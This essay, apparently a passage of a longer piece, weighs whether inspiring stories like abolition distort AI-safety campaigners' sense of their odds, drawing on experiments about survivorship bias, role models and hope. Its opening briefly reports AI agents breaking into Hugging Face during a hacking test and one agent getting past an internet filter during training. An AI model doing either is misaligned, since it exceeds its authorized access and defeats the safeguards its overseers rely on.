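In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it responded by taking a two-week pause from the training that prepares its latest models for release and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

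The next pause went further. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that the company would stop all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported that month.

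Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. It calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

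It was wrong to say that no leading AI company would ever stop a training run for safety reasons. But the companies imposed these pauses on themselves after trouble with their own systems, and could end them when they chose. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released another model ten days after Amodei's essay. Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

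Governments did less. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Mark Zuckerberg also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

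Some parts of AI safety look more like lost causes than others. Persuading companies to delay a model or interrupt training no longer looks hopeless, because they have done both. A binding international halt still looks hopeless, since the president of the country with the leading companies rejects even a slowdown. Informed people's estimates of the chance of avoiding catastrophe range from roughly zero to well above 50%, so the field as a whole doesn't clearly meet the definition of a lost cause.

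These events should affect estimates more than abolition does, because they would probably have gone differently if the prospects were different. Suppose someone starts with a 2% chance of a binding agreement in time. They judge that leading companies would be four times as likely to pause and call for a slower pace if such an agreement were coming as they would be if it were not. The odds rise from 2:98 to 8:98, so the chance becomes about 7.5%. They then judge that the president's refusal is half as likely if an agreement is coming, which lowers the chance to about 4%. These ratios are guesses, but even a ratio of 2 changes the estimate far more than the speaker's five stories did.

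Recent news can mislead people too. Hopeful campaigners may remember the pauses and forget the refusals, while despairing ones may do the reverse. People can at least look for both, because everyone is watching the same few companies and governments. The pauses shouldn't count as several independent signs of progress, since most followed a handful of related incidents. Executives may also call for restraint because it makes them look responsible. If so, they would be almost as likely to do it when no agreement is coming.

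Actions that require companies or governments to give something up are better evidence. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. A limit on training that both governments agreed to let inspectors check would change the odds a great deal, while another statement in favour of dialogue would hardly change them, because diplomats would issue one in either case.

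## Whether the examples still encourage people who know how they were chosen

A speaker who cites abolition can concede that it is weak evidence about the odds of an AI pause, but say the story was only meant to encourage people. People don't expect the fable of the tortoise and the hare to be representative of races. If listeners treat abolition and 1989 the same way, the examples can encourage them without misleading them about their chances.

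Lifchits and colleagues discuss the same defence of books about business success. Some critics of those books accept the defence, but the paper's experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

### Graduates, dropouts and a one-dollar bet

The researchers recruited 1,650 people online and described two unnamed start-ups, one founded by a college graduate and the other by a college dropout. Participants bet on which was more likely to become a "unicorn", a start-up that investors value at over a billion dollars. They earned 50 cents for taking part and another dollar if the company they chose became a unicorn. Nobody risked their own money, but answering honestly gave them the best chance of the bonus.

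Before betting, some participants saw five unicorns, each listed with a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same five companies, each listed with a founder who had dropped out. A control group saw no examples. Many unicorns have both kinds of founder. At Spotify, for example, Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek didn't.

Lifchits and colleagues also told people that plenty of unicorns had the other kind of founder. They then tested whether people understood how one-sided the five examples were, and that the companies in the bet would come from a representative database, and analysed only the 1,317 who answered correctly.

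| What people saw | Number of people | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" | Gave a causal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% | 49% |
| No examples | 460 | 47% | 74% | 66% |
| Five dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% | 32% |

People who saw five successful founders who had dropped out were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than people who saw five who had graduated. Both groups should have ignored the examples, since anyone can find five successful founders of either kind. Compared with the control group, seeing the graduates made people 40 points less likely to bet on the dropout, while seeing the dropouts made them 15 points more likely.

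Many participants explained their bet with a cause that nobody had suggested to them, such as the persistence it takes to finish a degree or the creativity of people who drop out. The control group did this most often, so the examples didn't make people more likely to invent such explanations, but they did affect which explanation people chose. Among those who gave one, 85% of the people who had seen graduates argued for the graduate, compared with 38% of those who had seen dropouts.

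The examples changed people's bets, so people did not treat them only as inspiration. Lifchits and colleagues are probably right to expect stronger effects outside the laboratory, because a speech about abolition is far more moving than a list of five names and the speaker seldom adds a warning.

However, the experiment was about companies, and most participants probably knew little about start-ups. Someone who has worked on AI safety for years already has an opinion about the odds, and five stories may not change it. The bet also forced people to choose a side, so a slight change of mind could reverse their choice. But their confidence ratings suggest a larger change. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), people who had seen graduates averaged 45 and people who had seen dropouts averaged −21.

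A bigger limit is that participants didn't have to estimate how often start-ups succeed. They could bet on the dropout and still think that both companies would almost certainly fail. The result suggests that stories of uncompromising abolitionists could persuade people that refusing to compromise works, even after they have been warned of Denrell's point that risky strategies look better among survivors. It doesn't show that the stories would raise anyone's estimate of the chance of winning.

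Everyone who saw examples also saw the warnings, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings helped. The gap might have been larger without them.

### Heroes who seem within reach

Psychologists have studied encouragement more directly by giving people a role model and measuring how they feel about themselves afterwards. In an experiment that Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda published in 1997, accounting students read about an outstanding graduating accounting student. First-year students then rated themselves more highly than first-years who had read nothing, but fourth-year students didn't, apparently because they had no time left to achieve the same. This suggests that abolition, which took decades, may not encourage people who think they have only five years.

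Lockwood and Kunda also found that a very successful teacher inspired future teachers, while a very successful accountant had no effect on them. But Lockwood (1998), in *How Do People Respond to Role Models*, showed that a shared obstacle can make up for a difference in occupation. Her example is a white feminist who sees herself in Martin Luther King because both are fighting discrimination. A computer scientist who works on AI safety against terrible odds could see themselves in an eighteenth-century abolitionist for a similar reason.

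In both of Lockwood's studies, a relevant role model made students with high self-esteem think better of themselves and students with low self-esteem think worse of themselves. Those with low self-esteem were less likely to believe they could become as successful as the role model. A story about overcoming obstacles may therefore discourage some of the people who most need encouragement. It won't necessarily discourage everyone who despairs over AI, since a person can be confident in their own abilities but still think humanity's chances are poor.

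More recent work hasn't settled which heroes are best. *Superstars Vs. Near Peers* (Ma and Balcetis, 2025), a conference poster on four studies with 450 people in total, reported that superstar mentors affected minority students' careers differently from mentors closer to the students' own level. The evidence was weaker than psychologists usually require (*p* < 0.10 instead of *p* < 0.05). Kate Luong and two colleagues studied media role models for women in 2020 and, according to a summary by Hébert, recommended emphasizing that the role models' success is attainable.

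That recommendation makes it harder to inspire people without making a claim about their odds, since telling them that a hero's success is attainable is such a claim. If role models encourage people mainly because their success seems attainable, then a speaker who inspires an audience with the story of abolition has probably also raised its estimate of the odds, even if unintentionally.

### Hope and complacency

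People are more likely to join a protest if they believe their group can achieve its aims, a belief psychologists call *group efficacy*. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 earlier results and found a correlation of 0.34 between group efficacy and collective action, which means efficacy accounts for about 12% of the variation in how much people do. The correlation was 0.35 for a sense of injustice and 0.38 for identifying with the group. Many of the results came from surveys, which can't show whether confidence leads people to act or acting makes them confident. Even so, a movement that can't honestly promise success can appeal to people's sense of injustice and their identification with the group, which are motives of about the same strength.

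Katharine Greenaway and colleagues reported in 2016 that, across four studies, people who felt more hopeful were more supportive of social change. Only one of the studies, an experiment with 58 people, tested whether hope caused that support.

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, found nearly the opposite for climate change. Growth in global carbon emissions had just slowed, and they wanted to know whether the good news would motivate people. In a survey of 574 people, motivation to cut emissions was linked much more strongly to negative emotions than to hope. They then had 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress on emissions. The optimistic message motivated people less than the pessimistic one. It made climate change seem less of a risk and didn't make people feel more able to do anything about it.

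*Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic* (Reynolds, 2020) also reports that appeals with a pessimistic ending may engage people more than those with an optimistic one. But a much larger study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) suggests that neither approach does very much. They tested eleven kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's sharing of climate change information the most, by about 12 percentage points. None of the messages made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) still describes an active debate about threatening and hopeful messages.

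Whether the examples still encourage people may depend on what those people are supposed to do. Sustainability Online's *Hope, not fear, can inspire creative problem-solving around sustainability, study suggests* describes two studies with close to 500 people, one of which compared a hopeful climate video with a frightening one. The hopeful video led to more creative thinking about solutions, which resembles an AI safety researcher's work more than recycling or marching does. That video also had cheerful music and mentioned possible solutions, so hope itself may not have caused the difference.

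Hornsey and Fielding's warning applies more to some hopeful messages about AI than to others. People who read their optimistic message relaxed because the news was about the problem itself. The example of abolition gives nobody a reason to think that AI is less dangerous, so it is less likely to make people complacent. The news that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 could well have that effect.

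None of these studies tested people who work on AI safety. Conservation biologists are in a similar position because they watch what they care about get worse, and they have argued for years about the value of hope. But Park, Williams and Zurba (2020) point out that researchers have paid relatively little attention to whether hope keeps conservation workers in their jobs. In AI safety, Yudkowsky based his view that people find it hard to work for a goal they don't expect to reach on an impression rather than a study.

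### How labour activists explained defeat

In *The collapse of a social movement*, Voss (1996) looked at the history of the Knights of Labor for what keeps people going for ten years, which a half-hour experiment can't show. The Knights were an American organization that tried to unite skilled and less-skilled workers. They had about 700,000 members in 1886 and had lost most of them by 1890. British workers had begun to build similarly inclusive "new unions", and their employers fought back hard too. These unions also lost most of their members in the early 1890s, but several survived, and their activists helped to build a socialist party.

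Voss argues that the British activists had *fortifying myths*, beliefs that let people make sense of a defeat and keep their faith in the movement until a better opportunity comes. British socialists could explain a lost strike as a stage in a long struggle and as evidence that workers also needed political power. The Knights had no comparable explanation. When they lost, many concluded that their whole approach had failed, and the craft unions that replaced them mostly left out less-skilled workers.

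According to a reading list at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Voss argues that the Knights lost because organized employers were strong, not because the Knights were weak. The missing myths matter to what happened after the defeat, not to the defeat itself. The evidence for their effect comes from two movements in two countries whose courts, employers and political parties also differed. Voss knew which movement had recovered before she looked for the reason. Many movements with a strong faith in final victory have disappeared anyway, including some that E. P. Thompson rescued from obscurity.

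The political scientist Karen Beckwith found something similar when she compared how defeated movements describe their losses. According to Wiklund, in *Smart management of defeat*, Beckwith found that people who say "we were fooled" seldom try again, because being fooled is shameful, while people who say they learned a lot or gave the other side a lot of trouble often come back. Wiklund uses this to explain why Sweden's anti-nuclear movement, whose members blamed politicians for deceiving them, nearly vanished after losing a referendum in 1980. But parliament promised after the vote to close every reactor by 2010, so some members may have stopped campaigning because they thought they had won enough.

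After Lebanon postponed its elections in 2013, activists who had organized intensely for eighteen months were exhausted and unsure what to do next. Musallam's *Failure in the air* describes how they stayed able to act by telling one another about their past efforts. Unlike the usual stories about abolition, these stories are about a movement's own losses. People who tell them already know that the efforts failed, so learning how the stories were chosen can't make them less encouraging.

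A myth that gives people strength can still mislead them about their odds. The British socialists' belief that history was on their side was a forecast, and a movement that can explain every defeat as a step towards victory cannot discover that it should stop. *Activism as a way of life* (Chamas, 2021) found that the desires and anxieties that helped activists in Beirut persist through routine failure could also keep them from advancing their aims. Members of an AI safety group could similarly enjoy each other's company so much that they stop asking whether their work reduces the danger.

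### What overrated odds cost

The Knights also show how a real victory can make people too confident. In 1885 they won a strike against railways controlled by Jay Gould, one of the richest and most hated men in America, and their membership grew about sevenfold within a year. In *Positive feedback in collective mobilization* (2003), the sociologist Michael Biggs includes inspiration, where some workers' success encourages others to try, among the mechanisms behind the huge wave of strikes in 1886. That spring the Knights struck against Gould's railways again and lost. Employers elsewhere counterattacked, and many workers who had won shorter hours lost them. The 1885 victory was recent and in the same industry, so it was far better evidence than a story from another century, but it was still a poor guide to what employers would do once they took the Knights seriously.

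Inspiring examples can also affect careers. *Superstar firms and college major choice* (Choi, Lou and Mukherjee, 2024) found that when an industry produces a few hugely successful companies, many more students choose related subjects, and these students then earn lower wages than they otherwise might when they start work. An earlier version of the paper reports that this harm can last for decades. Part of it probably comes from so many graduates competing for the same jobs. The comparison therefore fits technical AI safety, where many applicants compete for a small number of research posts, better than it fits a political movement, which may benefit from having more people.

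How much an overestimate of the odds harms someone in AI safety depends on what they would have done had they known the true odds. Suppose the true chance of success is 1% and stories of abolition lead people to believe it is 10%. Someone who would have joined at 1% anyway has lost little, unless the mistake also changes their strategy. But if they would have joined only at 10%, and have given up a medical career or put off having children to do so, they have made a sacrifice they would not have chosen at the true odds.

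Inflated hopes can also make the eventual despair worse. A campaigner who thinks an AI treaty has a 30% chance of passing each year would expect only a 17% chance of having no treaty after five years, and may conclude that something has gone badly wrong if that happens. Someone who put the yearly chance at 3% would have expected that outcome with 86% probability and would have little reason to be upset. The Commons Library's *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements* quotes Bill Moyer, an American activist who trained other campaigners, as saying that after a year or two "the high hopes of instant victory" turn into despair, and many people burn out or leave, sometimes just when the movement is about to make significant gains.

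Encouragement from these examples may be hardest to sustain for people who believe in the shortest deadlines. If they expect AI to become uncontrollable by a certain year, and that year passes with neither a treaty nor a catastrophe, they will need a reason to continue that doesn't depend on having been right about the date.

### Telling the story of the printing shop

A warning alone leaves much of the bias in place, but some researchers have reduced it further by making people think about what they can't see. Lifchits and colleagues cite two examples. Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer (2009) studied advertisements in which investment companies show only their best-performing funds, and found that readers discounted the figures when the selection was made obvious. Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Richard Larrick (2018) studied how shopkeepers estimate demand for something that keeps selling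 out. Sales figures don't include customers who left with nothing, so people order too little. Participants made better decisions when they had to write down an estimate of total demand, including missed sales, each time.

A speaker could borrow this method by asking the audience, before mentioning abolition, to write down how many similar movements they think have existed and how many of them won. Naming a few that lost, such as world federation and the single tax, alongside abolition would also help. This wouldn't tell the audience how often such movements win, but it would remind them that the losers have to be counted too.

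Stories that include failure can also be more encouraging. In 2016 Xiaodong Lin-Siegler and colleagues had 402 American high school students read about Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. Students who read about the scientists' struggles later did better in science than those who read only about the scientists' discoveries, and the benefit was greater for students with low marks. But because all three scientists eventually succeeded, their stories don't correct the impression that success is likely, even though they show that it isn't easy.

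The usual anecdote about the London committee against the slave trade goes roughly like this:

> In 1787 twelve men met in a London printing shop to end the slave trade. It was legal and profitable, and sensible people told them that they could not win. They refused to give up, and twenty years later Parliament banned the trade. They are worth remembering when people tell you that you can't stop AI.

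Everything in it about the committee is true, but the last two sentences invite the listener to treat one win as a forecast. A more careful speaker could tell it from the point of view of the man who owned the shop:

In 1787 twelve men met in James Phillips's printing shop in London to campaign against the slave trade. They didn't know whether they would win, and many people have worked just as hard for causes that lost. In 1788 Parliament limited how many captives a ship could carry. In 1789 Phillips printed a plan of a slave ship with hundreds of people packed side by side, to show people what the trade was. Parliament kept voting against a ban, and Phillips died in 1799 without knowing whether the campaign would succeed.

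Here Phillips's reasons for acting would have been just as good if the trade had survived another century. He also sees some results within his lifetime, as Havel did with his petition for political prisoners. The speaker no longer uses the victory as an argument, though the listener still knows that the trade was abolished in 1807, and we know Phillips's name partly because his side won.

The careful version might also be less encouraging. An organizer could test this at an AI safety conference by giving one group the usual version, another the careful version and a third no story, then asking everyone to estimate the odds of success and checking a few months later who was still working on AI safety. If the careful version kept more people working than no story did, without raising their estimates, it could encourage people without misleading them. If only the usual version helped, speakers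 would have to decide whether to encourage people by misleading them.
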